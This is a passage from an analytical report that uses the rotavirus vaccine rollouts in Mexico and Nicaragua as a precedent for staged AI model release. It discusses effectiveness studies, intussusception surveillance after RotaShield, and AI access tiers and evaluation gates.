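# Rotavirus Vaccine Rollouts in Mexico and Nicaragua as a Precedent for Staged AI Release

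## What is a phased vaccine rollout, and what is a staged AI release?

A phased vaccine introduction gives a vaccine to some places or groups first and to the rest later. India introduced rotavirus vaccine by region, starting with four states in 2016 and adding five in 2017 and two in 2018, according to *Partnering to Reduce Rotavirus through Nationwide Vaccine Introduction* by JSI, which helped with the rollout. Australia introduced it by group, first to the Indigenous population in October 2006 and then to the rest of the country in July 2007, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Safety of rotavirus vaccines*. Similarly, in a staged AI release, the developer gives an AI model to a limited set of users first and to more users later.

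Mexico and Nicaragua were among the first countries to vaccinate infants against rotavirus. Mexico introduced the vaccine in three steps during 2006 and 2007, Nicaragua introduced it nationwide from October 2006, and both measured its effects early. Vaccines are an attractive model for AI release because they go to millions of healthy people after trials too small to show every rare harm, so health authorities have had to learn to monitor a product while its use is still growing. AI developers are in much the same position on launch day, when they have tested a system in the laboratory but the public has not yet used it.

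A web search found no published comparison between the rotavirus programmes and AI release, so this report has no earlier debate to draw on. The closest match was advice from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) on introducing AI tools to health care staff one group at a time.

### Rotavirus and its vaccines

Rotavirus is an intestinal virus that infected nearly every child by the age of five before vaccines arrived. It destroys cells at the tips of the villi, the tiny projections through which the small intestine absorbs water and food. This causes watery diarrhoea, usually with vomiting, and without rehydration the loss of water and salts can lead to shock and death. Babies have little fluid to spare, and most of the children who die are in their first year. No drug acts against the virus itself, so survival depends mostly on how quickly someone can replace the fluid. In its position paper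 *Rotavirus vaccines* (2021), WHO estimated that the virus killed more than 500,000 children in 2000 and put over two million in hospital.

The toll has fallen much since then, though estimates vary. The Sabin Vaccine Institute's *20 Years of Rotavirus Vaccines* gives 108,000 deaths for 2021. *Etiology and incidence of diarrhea requiring hospitalization in children under 5 years* (Soeters, Antoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that attribute 24% to 35% of that year's roughly 340,000 to 440,000 childhood diarrhoea deaths to rotavirus, or about 80,000 to 155,000 deaths.

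Clean water does not solve the problem of rotavirus. The virus caused a similar share of severe childhood diarrhoea, 35% to 40%, in rich and poor countries, according to *Chapter 19* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's vaccine handbook (Cortese and Haber, 2021). Earlier infection does protect children. Researchers who followed 200 Mexican infants from birth to the age of two found that one infection gave 87% protection against later moderate or severe rotavirus illness, and two gave 100%. The vaccines imitate that first infection. A baby swallows drops of live, weakened virus, which multiplies in the gut and provokes an immune response without the dangerous illness.

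Two such vaccines reached the market in time for the programmes of 2006. Rotarix, from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), contains one weakened human strain and is given to infants in two doses. RotaTeq, from Merck, contains five strains that combine human and cow rotavirus and is given in three. Mexico began with Rotarix and Nicaragua with RotaTeq. The extra dose requires another clinic visit, which an infant might miss. *15-year experience with rotavirus vaccination in Mexico* (Guzman-Holst, Ortega-Barria and colleagues, 2021), a review whose writers all worked for GSK, cites a Mexican study in which more infants completed the Rotarix course than the RotaTeq course. More than 140 countries now use a rotavirus vaccine (Carter, Steele and colleagues, 2026, *Rotavirus Vaccines at 20 Years*).

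Researchers express how well a vaccine works in ordinary use as vaccine effectiveness, the proportional fall in disease risk among vaccinated people:

effectiveness = 1 − (risk among the vaccinated ÷ risk among the unvaccinated)

If 10 in every 1,000 unvaccinated infants are hospitalized with rotavirus, compared with 2 in every 1,000 vaccinated infants, the vaccine's effectiveness against hospitalization is 80%. Cortese and Haber cite effectiveness of 84% for RotaTeq and 83% for Rotarix against emergency visits and hospital stays in the United States.

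A birth cohort is all the children born in a country in a given period. In Mexico it was more than two million a year. Infants can receive the rotavirus vaccine only within a narrow age window, which opens at about six weeks and closes, on the makers' schedules, at 24 weeks for Rotarix and 32 weeks for RotaTeq. Even a nationwide launch therefore starts with a small share of the country's children and adds one cohort after another, so in that sense every rotavirus programme is phased by age.

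The known rare danger of rotavirus vaccines is intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another like a closing telescope. It led to the withdrawal of an earlier vaccine, RotaShield, within a year of its introduction in the United States in 1998. Cortese and Haber put the risk at about one case for every 10,000 infants who took a first dose, with the sharpest rise between 3 and 14 days afterwards. *Overview of the Development, Impacts, and Challenges of Live-Attenuated Oral Rotavirus Vaccines* (Folorunso and Sebolai, 2020) gives a smaller risk for the current vaccines, of one to six extra cases per 100,000 immunised children. Intussusception after vaccination can kill an infant, but it is a self-limiting harm in the sense that it falls only on those who receive the vaccine and stops growing when no one receives any more.

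Finding something so rare takes surveillance, an organised effort to detect cases. Passive surveillance waits for doctors and clinics to send in reports. It is cheap and can cover a whole country, but it misses an unknown number of cases. Active surveillance searches for every case at chosen sites, which gives a reliable count for those sites only. Australia used both at once for intussusception, with passive reporting nationally and enhanced surveillance at four sites. Mexico later searched for the same condition at 221 hospitals. The WHO network that Soeters and colleagues describe aims to enrol every child admitted with diarrhoea at 38 surveillance sites, and had enrolled 70,750 children by the end of 2022.

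### What it means to release an AI model

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. Releasing a model means deciding who may run it and on whose computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the options on a spectrum from a fully closed service to free download, with arrangements such as researcher-only access in between.

Internal use is the most restricted option, in which only the developer's staff have the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as deployment too, and notes that outsiders know little about it. Under trusted access, the developer admits users it has vetted. For example, OpenAI gives unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model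 for general use* (2026). General hosted access lets anyone who signs up use the model through a chat window or an API (a connection for other people's software), but the model still runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. With open weights, the developer publishes the model file itself.

The biggest change on this spectrum comes when people can download a model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do after release: monitor use, limit how much each customer gets, investigate abuse, update the protections, cut someone off, or shut the model down. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove its protections and pass it on without the developer knowing. A health ministry keeps more control over a vaccine because it can stop giving new doses, even though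 it cannot take back those already given. A developer who regrets publishing a model's weights cannot stop others from copying them.

Developers choose a model's safeguards separately from who gets access to it. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for everyone, with classifiers that divert risky questions to an older model, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of security specialists, with some of those safeguards removed. The small early group in a staged release may therefore have the more dangerous version, whereas in a phased vaccine rollout, infants in the last district normally get the same vaccine as infants in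 the first.

The number of people who use a model depends on more than permission to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, which makes a model's components available, from access, which covers the computing power, skill and money people need to use them. A large open model is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it. Vaccination has the same gap between a decision and the number of people it reaches. Soeters and colleagues report that average global coverage with the final dose of rotavirus vaccine was 59% in 2024.

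### Four reasons for going in stages

People may widen access in stages for different reasons, and a rollout that serves one reason might do nothing for the others.

The simplest reason for a staged rollout is a shortage of supply or money. Folorunso and Sebolai list Rotarix at $2.10 a dose for the poorest countries, when oral polio vaccine cost $0.19, and describe production far below world demand. According to Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries pay for vaccines, short supplies delayed introductions in several countries in 2018. Shortages affect AI releases too. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, remove it, and restore it when it had the computing capacity. Those steps didn't protect anyone from the model, because anyone could already buy access to the same model through the API.

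Another reason is to learn from early users. DiMe describes a phased rollout as one where a small part of an organisation goes first and its experience shapes what the others get. Suppose a hospital has enough software to give every clinic an AI note-taking tool, and the tool poses little danger. The hospital might still try it in one clinic first to see where staff have trouble using it.

A third purpose of staging is to limit the damage if something is wrong. At RotaShield's rate of one case of intussusception per 10,000 infants, a programme causes about 5 cases if it stops after 50,000 infants and about 200 if it stops after a birth cohort of two million. A developer can also limit damage by choosing who gets access. Anthropic planned to offer Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards to a small number of researchers, which would keep most people from using the unprotected version.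 Scarcity cannot explain that limit, because the same model was on general sale. Nor can learning about misuse, because well-behaved biologists will not teach the company much about how a malicious user would behave.

Finally, a stage can give others time to prepare. Before its general release, Anthropic gave an earlier model of this class to companies that defend or run critical software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in that software. That release also limited damage. A developer could use a stage only to give others time by setting a fixed date for publishing a model's weights and letting software maintainers use the model for three months beforehand. This would save no computing power, the developer would not need to learn anything from it, and it would limit later harm only through the repairs the maintainers made.

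The reasons also imply different choices about who should go first. If the aim is to learn how the public will use a product, the early group should resemble the public. If the aim is to limit damage, the group should be small or unusually trustworthy, which makes it less like the public. If the aim is preparation, it should consist of those at risk of attack. A developer that cites all four reasons for a single limited release has probably achieved some of these aims better than others.

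### What turns a stage into a gate

None of these reasons requires anyone to check a result before moving on, but an evaluation gate does. In this report, an evaluation gate is a test that determines whether the next stage begins. It has five parts: a measure, a pass mark, a sample or period, a decision-maker and a consequence. The pass mark and the consequence are fixed before the result is known.

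Suppose a country wants to vaccinate one province before the others (the numbers here are invented). It might use active surveillance to count cases of intussusception in the week after a first dose, among all infants vaccinated in the province in the first year. A national safety committee then decides whether the other provinces can start. They do not start if there are more than 5 extra cases per 100,000 infants.

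Removing any part weakens the arrangement in a different way. If officials set no pass mark beforehand, they can accept whatever number arrives. If nobody has fixed the sample or period, they can stop counting at a convenient moment. If nobody is named to decide, nobody is responsible for acting on a bad result, even if it concerns everyone. And if the result has no consequence, the country is running a study beside a rollout whose timetable it has already settled. The study may be excellent and may save lives later on, but the stage is not a gate, because its result cannot stop the next stage.

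Many real arrangements fall in between. When Anthropic limited its first Mythos-class model to a small group in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer such abilities to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it judged the safeguards robust enough. The wider release had a condition, and it was clear who decided whether it was met, but the company's launch announcement did not specify what test result would have kept the model back.

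## How did Mexico and Nicaragua introduce the vaccine, and what did it achieve?

Mexico took fifteen months to extend rotavirus vaccination from a few hundred municipalities to the whole country, while Nicaragua offered the vaccine nationwide from the start. Deaths from childhood diarrhoea in Mexico then fell by about a third, and vaccination probably accounts for much but not all of that fall. In Nicaragua the vaccine prevented roughly half of the rotavirus cases serious enough to need hospital treatment, well below the 98% protection against severe illness measured in its main trial.

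### Mexico's three steps

In February 2006 Mexico's health ministry began giving Rotarix to infants under six months old in 489 municipalities across 14 states. It chose these municipalities because they had the country's highest proportions of indigenous people, according to *Mortalidad por enfermedad diarreica en menores, antes y después de la introducción* (Esparza-Aguilar, Bautista-Márquez and colleagues, 2009). All four authors worked at the ministry's centre for child and adolescent health. They call the children in this phase the most susceptible part of the population and say the programme aimed to prevent 1,000 rotavirus deaths a year. They do not describe the phase as a test of the vaccine, and greater need was reason enough to start in those places even if nobody planned to measure anything there.

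Mexico also had less need to test the vaccine than many countries, because Rotarix trials had included Mexican infants. According to Guzman-Holst and colleagues, 13,246 of the 63,225 infants in the largest trial were Mexican. The vaccine cut severe rotavirus illness by 85% in that trial.

Sources disagree about the size of the first step in Mexico's rollout. Richardson and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of rotavirus vaccination on death from childhood diarrhea in Mexico*, put it at about 69,600 doses and less than 5% of the birth cohort. Esparza-Aguilar and colleagues count 157,000 doses. It is unclear why the figures differ, but the step was small by either count. At two doses each, 157,000 doses would complete the course for about 78,500 infants, or 4% of a cohort of two million. Those doses went to 20,503 localities, an average of fewer than eight per locality.

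The programme next expanded in November 2006, to infants anywhere in Mexico whose families had cover from IMSS, the social security institute for private-sector employees. In May 2007 the ministry opened it to all infants born after 1 February 2007. By December 2007, 74% of children under 12 months had received at least one dose. Many studies give 2007 as the year Mexico introduced the vaccine because they count from the national launch in May.

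Each step therefore reached a different kind of family. Results from small indigenous communities would have been a poor guide to the vaccine's performance among the children of salaried workers, who tend to have better nutrition and live closer to a hospital. The first step also included too few children to show much about a side effect as rare as intussusception.

### Nicaragua's nationwide start

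Nicaragua, unlike Mexico, introduced the vaccine in every district at once. From 27 October 2006, every infant in the country born after 27 August was eligible for RotaTeq, and the programme then grew only as more children were born. The president hosted a launch at his home in Managua on 17 November, and PATH's *First GAVI-eligible country marks official introduction of rotavirus vaccine* (2006) dates the first vaccinations to that day.

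Merck, the maker of RotaTeq, donated the vaccine for three years. Gavi's *Rotavirus vaccine demonstration to help accelerate progress against a leading killer* (2006) described the project as a demonstration. Merck and the government wanted to show that a poor country could introduce a new vaccine quickly, deliver it through its existing clinics and achieve a measurable benefit, but the programme did not depend on the result. Nicaragua suited the purpose because it already had high vaccination rates and a system for reporting diarrhoea. It had also suffered a severe rotavirus outbreak in 2005, with 47,470 medical consultations and 52 child deaths.

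The partners agreed on a study of the vaccine's impact, and it enrolled its first child in February 2007. They planned no interim analysis. They also had little record of how common rotavirus had been before the vaccine arrived, because clinics had reported cases of diarrhoea without testing for the cause. So researchers compared diarrhoea of all kinds before and after vaccination, and also compared vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones.

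Uptake was fast. By the end of 2007, the health ministry in the state of León reported that 98% of eligible infants had received a first dose, 93% a second and 77% all three.

### Deaths from diarrhoea in Mexico

Richardson and colleagues used Mexico's death records for a simple before-and-after comparison. They compared 2008 with a baseline of 2003 to 2006, leaving out 2007 because the vaccine became available nationally only partway through that year.

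A median of 1,793 children under five died of diarrhoea each year in the baseline period, compared with 1,118 in 2008. The death rate, which accounts for changes in the number of children, fell by 35%, from 18.1 to 11.8 per 100,000. It fell by 41% among infants under one and 29% among one-year-olds. The fall at ages two to four was too small to distinguish from chance.

This age pattern is the best reason to credit the vaccine with the drop. Cleaner water or better treatment should help three-year-olds as much as babies, but the drop was steepest in the age group that had received the vaccine. The pattern is not conclusive, because severe rotavirus illness occurs mostly in the first two years of life, so older children had less to gain from any improvement that reduced it.

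The result for one-year-olds is harder to explain, since Richardson and colleagues considered few of them young enough to have been part of the programme. One possible explanation is herd protection, which Sartori, Nascimento and colleagues (2015) define in *Methods and challenges for the health impact assessment of vaccination programs* as the benefit to unvaccinated people when vaccination reduces the spread of an infection. A vaccinated baby who does not catch rotavirus cannot pass it on to an older brother or sister.

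However, the vaccine may also have protected some one-year-olds directly. In January 2008 every one-year-old in Mexico had been born too early for the national programme, but by December almost all had been born after its cut-off of 1 February 2007. Averaged over the year, about four in ten one-year-olds had been eligible, and some others had received the vaccine in the two earlier steps. The 29% fall therefore reflects direct protection, herd protection and whatever else was reducing diarrhoea deaths, and national death counts cannot separate these effects.

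Something besides the vaccine was certainly reducing deaths, which had been falling for years before it was introduced. Esparza-Aguilar and colleagues name better hygiene, sanitation and oral rehydration as likely reasons. Their counts also show that deaths fell 19%, from 1,827 in 2005 to 1,483 in 2006. That drop is hard to attribute to the vaccine because only a small share of infants had received it that year.

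Deaths fell by about 6% a year between 2000 and 2005. By a rough calculation, Mexico would have had about 1,520 deaths in 2008 if that decline had continued from the 2005 figure, or about 1,310 if it had continued from the lower 2006 figure. The actual number, 1,118, was 26% below the first projection and 15% below the second. Both reductions are substantial, but smaller than the headline figure of 35%.

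Rotavirus caused perhaps 40% of severe childhood diarrhoea before vaccination. If 74% of infants had received the vaccine and it prevented 85% of their severe rotavirus illness, its direct effect would have been to reduce infant deaths from diarrhoea by about 25% (0.40 × 0.74 × 0.85). These deaths actually fell by 41%. Herd protection and the older downward trend may each account for part of the difference.

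The death records also count diarrhoea deaths from every cause, which makes the effect of a rotavirus vaccine harder to see. Pharmacy Times (2026) describes a study of 27,252 children in 24 countries in which at least one dose of vaccine cut the risk of death from confirmed rotavirus illness by about 76%. The reduction in deaths from gastroenteritis of all causes was only about 21%, and the researchers could not rule out zero reduction.

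### What later Mexican data added

The fall in childhood diarrhea deaths lasted more than one season. This matters because rotavirus seasons vary in severity, so a fall in a single year could have been luck. *Childhood Diarrhea Deaths after Rotavirus Vaccination in Mexico* (2011), a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports about 2,640 fewer childhood deaths over three rotavirus seasons. It also reports that the reductions spread to older age groups as vaccinated children grew into them, a pattern that a general improvement in health care would not be expected to produce. The letter concludes only that "some mortality reduction is likely attributable to vaccination".

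Hospital records show the same decline. Guzman-Holst and colleagues summarise a study of 306 hospitals in which diarrhoea admissions among children under five were 11% below the baseline in 2008 and 40% below it in 2009. Among infants, the falls were 25% and 52%. Sartori and colleagues, summarising the same study, note that only infants benefited in the first year and that one-year-olds also benefited in the second. The study's researchers compared these figures with admissions for all causes to check that hospitals were not simply admitting fewer children.

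The seasons provide another check. In Mexico rotavirus circulates all year but is most common in winter. Before the vaccine, deaths from diarrhoea had already declined in summer, while a winter peak persisted. A rotavirus vaccine should therefore do most of its work in winter. This is what a study of the decade after the national launch found, as Guzman-Holst and colleagues report it:

| Outcome in children under five | Fall over the whole year | Fall in rotavirus seasons |
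|---|---|---|
| Deaths from diarrhoea | 52.6% | 66.9% |
| Hospital admissions for diarrhoea | 46% | 64.7% |
| New cases of diarrhoea | 15.5% | 28.7% |

The benefit was larger for deaths and hospital stays than for ordinary cases, which fits the fact that rotavirus causes a larger share of severe diarrhoea than of mild diarrhoea. These long-run figures cover both vaccines because Mexico switched from Rotarix to RotaTeq in 2011.

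Long-run totals need more caution. *Vaccine coverage and compliance in Mexico with the two-dose and three-dose rotavirus* cites 959 deaths and 5,831 hospital stays averted each year. But 959 deaths is about 53% of the toll before vaccination, which is the entire decline over the period, so the figure includes any deaths averted by better sanitation and treatment during the same years.

Oral vaccines often protect less well in poor populations, so researchers also asked whether the vaccine had helped Mexico's poorer regions as much as its richer ones. Gastañaduy, Sánchez-Uribe and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Rotavirus Vaccine on Diarrhea Mortality in Different Socioeconomic Regions*, divided the country into three regions by level of development. Deaths from diarrhoea fell by 45% in the north, 55% in the centre and 43% in the south, the poorest of the three. The similar declines are reassuring,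 but they do not prove that the vaccine worked equally well everywhere, because other improvements may have contributed more in one region than in another.

### Did the early states do better?

Mexico's phased introduction seems to offer a better test than any comparison over time. If the vaccine saved lives, deaths should have fallen sooner in the states where it arrived first. Esparza-Aguilar and colleagues made this comparison. They set the 14 states that contained the first 489 municipalities against the rest of the country, and the most striking difference was among children aged one to four:

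| Deaths from diarrhoea, ages one to four | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 early states | 436 | 330 | 243 |
| Other states | 204 | 143 | 176 |

Over the two years, deaths fell by an average of 25.3% a year in the early states and 3.4% a year in the others. At first sight, the vaccine appears to have had a large effect.

The vaccine almost certainly does not explain why deaths at ages one to four fell more on average in the early states, because hardly any of these children could have been vaccinated. The programme began in February 2006 with infants under six months old, and the oldest of them did not turn one until about August. Deaths at ages one to four fell by 24% in the early states that year, and by 30% in the other states, which had no vaccine until November. The average fall was smaller in the other states because their deaths rose again in 2007, by 23% from a small number.

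The figures for 2007 are not much more convincing. The paper's death rates imply that about 3.5 million children aged one to four lived in the early states. Even if each of the 157,000 doses had gone to a different child, and all those children had turned one, fewer than 5% of the age group would have received any vaccine in the first phase. Those children lived in places with a high risk of death, so they may have accounted for more than 5% of the deaths. Herd protection might also have prevented a few deaths, but neither effect comes close to explaining a 44% fall in two years.

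An early effect should appear in infants, and among them the gap between the two groups of states was much smaller. In the early states, the infant death rate fell by 4.6% a year before 2006 and by 15.8% a year afterwards. In the other states, it fell by 9.0% a year before 2006 and by 13.9% a year afterwards. The decline sped up more in the early states, by 11.2 percentage points against 4.9, which is consistent with some benefit from the vaccine. But it also sped up in the other states, where the vaccine had not yet arrived or had only just arrived, so something other than the vaccine was probably contributing as well.

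The groups were poorly suited to the question. The researchers counted deaths across whole states, although most municipalities in the early states had to wait for the vaccine. From November 2006 the vaccine also reached insured infants in the comparison states, and from May 2007 it was available to young infants everywhere. A more precise study would have compared deaths in the 489 early municipalities with deaths in similar municipalities that were still waiting.

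The paper labels its national death rates as deaths per 1,000 children, but the figures only make sense per 100,000. At 13.2 deaths per 1,000, Mexico would have lost well over 100,000 young children to diarrhoea in 2007, but the paper reports 1,267 deaths. The later review by Guzman-Holst and colleagues swaps the paper's results for the two age groups. The swap wrongly shows the larger fall in infants, as one would expect from an infant vaccine, and so hides the main reason to doubt the comparison.

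Esparza-Aguilar and colleagues attributed the decline only "in part" to the vaccine and called for a longer evaluation with more children vaccinated. The evidence that the vaccine saved lives in Mexico comes mostly from the years after the national launch rather than from the phases before it.

### Counting diarrhoea in Nicaragua

Nicaragua's first results came from health ministry counts of diarrhoea. In 2007 the number of episodes fell by 23% among infants and by 6% among children aged one to four, who were born too early for the vaccine. Hospital admissions for diarrhoea fell by 12% among infants and rose by about 5% among the older children.

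The 23% fall is more than the vaccine could easily have produced by the 2007 rotavirus season, although the contrast with the older children, who serve as a comparison group, looks promising. Only about 26% of infants had received two or three doses by then, and earlier research had found rotavirus in 28% of Nicaraguan children treated for diarrhoea. Even if two or three doses had protected perfectly, the direct effect would have been a fall of about 7% (0.26 × 0.28). Rotavirus causes a higher share of diarrhoea in season, and single doses may have helped, but these would not easily account for the rest of the fall. A mild rotavirus season could explain some of it.

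A longer study in the state of León shows how uncertain such counts can be. *Changes in Childhood Diarrhea Incidence in Nicaragua Following 3 Years of Universal* (Becker-Dreps, Paniagua and colleagues, 2011) compared infants' visits for diarrhoea before October 2006 with those after August 2007. From January to March, the usual rotavirus season, the rate fell by 15%, from 28.7 to 24.4 episodes per 100 infants per year. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 29% to a rise of 2%. In the rest of the year the rate rose, by as much as 34% between July and September.

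The researchers found no biological reason for a rotavirus vaccine to cause more diarrhoea in other months, and suspected that clinics had become better at reporting it. A strike by health workers had probably reduced reports before the vaccine arrived. Afterwards, mobile phones made reporting easier, health workers began visiting families at home, and publicity for the vaccine may have encouraged parents to seek care.

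The estimate also depended on how many infants lived in León. Official figures showed the population of young children shrinking quickly. When Becker-Dreps and colleagues instead used the 2006 population for every year, the fall during the rotavirus season doubled to 31% and the rise in other months disappeared. Active surveillance from before the launch would have avoided the reporting problem, but would have required monitoring 107 health facilities for seven years.

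### How the case-control studies worked

A case-control study avoids much of this trouble because it does not need to count every episode of diarrhoea. Researchers find children who have the disease (the cases) and similar children who do not (the controls), then check how many in each group had been vaccinated. If the vaccine works, a smaller share of the cases than of the controls should have been vaccinated.

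A team led by Manish Patel of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied the vaccine at four Nicaraguan hospitals between June 2007 and June 2008, and published the results in *Association between pentavalent rotavirus vaccine and severe rotavirus diarrhea among children* (2009). The team enrolled 285 children with laboratory-confirmed rotavirus who needed an overnight stay or fluids through a drip. For comparison, it enrolled 840 children from the same neighbourhoods and 690 from the hospitals.

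Such a study cannot measure the risk of illness directly, because the researchers decide how many sick and healthy children to include. They use odds instead:

effectiveness = 1 − (odds of vaccination among cases ÷ odds of vaccination among controls)

Among the cases, 55% had received three doses and 18% none, so the odds of full vaccination were 55 to 18, or about 3.1. Among the controls, the figures were 57% and 12%, for odds of about 4.8. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.64 and an effectiveness of 36%. The published analysis compared each case with its own matched controls and found an odds ratio of 0.54 and an effectiveness of 46%. Because rotavirus illness this serious is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks usually used to define vaccine effectiveness.

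The vaccine was 58% effective against severe rotavirus diarrhoea and 77% effective against very severe cases, although the 77% figure is based on only 54 children.

*Duration of Protection of Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Nicaragua* (Patel, Pedreira and colleagues, 2012) continued the work through 2010 with 1,016 cases. It compared them with two control groups: children who had diarrhoea but tested negative for rotavirus, and children without diarrhoea. The table shows vaccine effectiveness, calculated from the odds ratios in both studies.

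| Study and comparison | Odds ratio | Effectiveness (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: hospital stay or drip | 0.54 | 46% (18% to 64%) |
| 2009: severe illness | 0.42 | 58% (30% to 74%) |
| 2009: very severe illness | 0.23 | 77% (39% to 92%) |
| 2012: controls with other diarrhoea | 0.55 | 45% (26% to 59%) |
| 2012: controls without diarrhoea | 0.30 | 70% (60% to 78%) |
| 2012: children under one | 0.36 | 64% (43% to 78%) |
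| 2012: children aged one and over | 0.70 | 30% (−5% to 53%) |

For the same rotavirus cases, the 2012 estimate of the vaccine's effectiveness was 45% when the controls were children with other kinds of diarrhoea and 70% when they were children without diarrhoea. The lower figure is more believable because the controls with diarrhoea were more like the rotavirus cases in their living conditions and in the other vaccines they had received. If better-off families are more likely both to vaccinate their children and to keep them out of hospital, comparing sick children with better-off controls makes the vaccine look more effective than it is.

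In the impact study that Merck paid for, the results also depended heavily on who the controls were. Estimated effectiveness against severe illness was 87% with controls from the community, 64% with controls from hospitals, and 76% with both combined. All these estimates indicate that the vaccine worked, but they differ on how well.

### Carrying a trial result to another country

RotaTeq prevented 98% of severe rotavirus diarrhoea in a trial conducted mainly in Finland and the United States. Nicaragua was the first developing country where researchers could measure the vaccine's protection against severe disease in routine use, and the first published estimate there was 58%.

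The strain of virus may have affected how well the vaccine worked. HealthDay's *Rotavirus vaccine studied in Nicaraguan children* reported that a single strain, G2P[4], caused 88% of the cases in the 2009 study, and that the researchers warned it was a less common one. *Effectiveness of Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccine Against a Diverse Range of Circulating Strains* reports a different dominant strain in each year from 2008 to 2010. The vaccinated children were also growing older over those years, so a change in protection could come from the new strain or from the longer time since vaccination.

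Nicaragua and Finland differed in more than their rotavirus strains. Becker-Dreps and colleagues list other conditions that might make an oral vaccine less effective in a poor country: infants often receive oral polio vaccine at the same time, more of them are malnourished or breastfed, and clinics may have trouble keeping the vaccine cold. The Nicaraguan studies did not show how much each of these mattered.

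Later trials found a similar shortfall outside Nicaragua. RotaTeq was 48.3% effective against severe rotavirus illness in Asia and 39.3% effective in Africa over nearly two years, according to BioCentury's *RotaTeq*. Rotarix gave 49% protection in a trial in Malawi. It apparently did better in Mexico, where a study of a 2010 outbreak in the southern state of Chiapas estimated 94% effectiveness against hospital admission. But the study had only 14 cases and 29 controls, so its confidence interval ran from 16% to 100%.

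A less effective vaccine can still prevent more illness where the disease is common. In the African trial, severe rotavirus illness fell from about 5.0 to 3.0 cases per 100 children per year, so vaccination prevented about two. In a hypothetical richer country with one severe case per 100 children per year, a vaccine that prevented 98% of cases would prevent slightly less than one. Lower efficacy alone would therefore have been a poor reason to withhold the vaccine from Nicaragua. But it mattered for planning, because a ministry that expected a 98% reduction would have overestimated how many hospital beds it could free.

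It would also have overestimated the effect on diarrhoea in general. Bucardo, Reyes and colleagues (2014), in *Predominance of Norovirus and Sapovirus in Nicaragua after Implementation of Universal Rotavirus*, tested 330 Nicaraguan children with diarrhoea in 2009 and 2010, when vaccine coverage in the group was 95%. They found rotavirus in 8%, compared with 28% in the earlier research. Norovirus, another intestinal virus, was the most common of the viruses they looked for, at 24%. The studies covered different places and patients, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the vaccine reducing rotavirus without reducing other causes of diarrhoea.

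A trial result thus applies to a new population only to the extent that the conditions that produced it are also present there. The same is true when a developer tests an AI system with vetted specialists and then opens it to the public, whose requests and habits may be quite different. Time can matter as much as place. In Nicaragua, the vaccine was 64% effective in children under one but only 30% effective in older children, and the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect in the older group. A study that stopped at the children's first birthdays would have missed this weakness.

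## How was the vaccine's rare side effect found, and could the first phase have shown it?

About three years after Rotarix went nationwide in Mexico, researchers established that it slightly raises the risk of intussusception in Mexican infants. The first phase was too small to show a risk that low, though it could have shown one as large as RotaShield's. Researchers were looking for intussusception because RotaShield, an earlier vaccine, had been withdrawn over it.

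### RotaShield

US regulators knew of a possible problem when they licensed RotaShield on 31 August 1998. In trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants in the control groups. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, but the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring once the vaccine was in use.

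By 7 July 1999, the US passive reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) bulletin *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. That number alone was no cause for alarm. Clinics had given about 1.5 million doses by June, and before the vaccine existed, about 51 in every 100,000 infants were hospitalized with intussusception each year. At that rate, 14 to 16 infants would be expected to fall ill by chance in the week after a dose, and the reports included only 11 who did.

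The timing was more worrying, because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, whereas coincidental cases would have been spread over the following months. Doctors also report only some of the cases they see. In the previous eight years, they had reported only four cases of intussusception after any other vaccine, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*.

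CDC had two sources of better data, both small. At a health plan in northern California, 3 of 9,802 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception. The rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, where the manufacturer had distributed 62,916 doses, five infants developed intussusception within two weeks of a dose. CDC concluded that neither source had enough cases to show whether the vaccine raised the risk. Minnesota's programme was about as large as the lower estimate for Mexico's first phase, 69,600 doses.

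CDC still advised doctors on 16 July 1999 to postpone RotaShield until November. It expected more data within months, and in most of the country the rotavirus season was four to six months away, so a delay would do little harm. Larger studies then confirmed the suspicion. Infants were 37 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after a first dose as unvaccinated infants were, and the vaccine caused one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October.

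By the end of the year, the passive system had 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August, compared with 15 reports in early July. Most of those reports arrived after the suspension had made news. A passive system can signal a possible problem, as this one did, but the number of reports depends heavily on whether doctors have a reason to send them.

### Trials of more than 60,000 infants

After RotaShield, regulators wanted evidence on intussusception before they licensed another rotavirus vaccine. A trial of a few thousand infants can show that a vaccine prevents a common illness, but it will probably include no cases of a side effect that affects one infant in 10,000. Merck and GSK therefore each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

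The Rotarix trial enrolled 63,225 infants in Latin America and Finland, about half of whom received the vaccine. Guzman-Holst and colleagues report that 6 vaccinated infants and 7 on placebo developed intussusception within 31 days of a dose. The RotaTeq trial showed no increased risk either.

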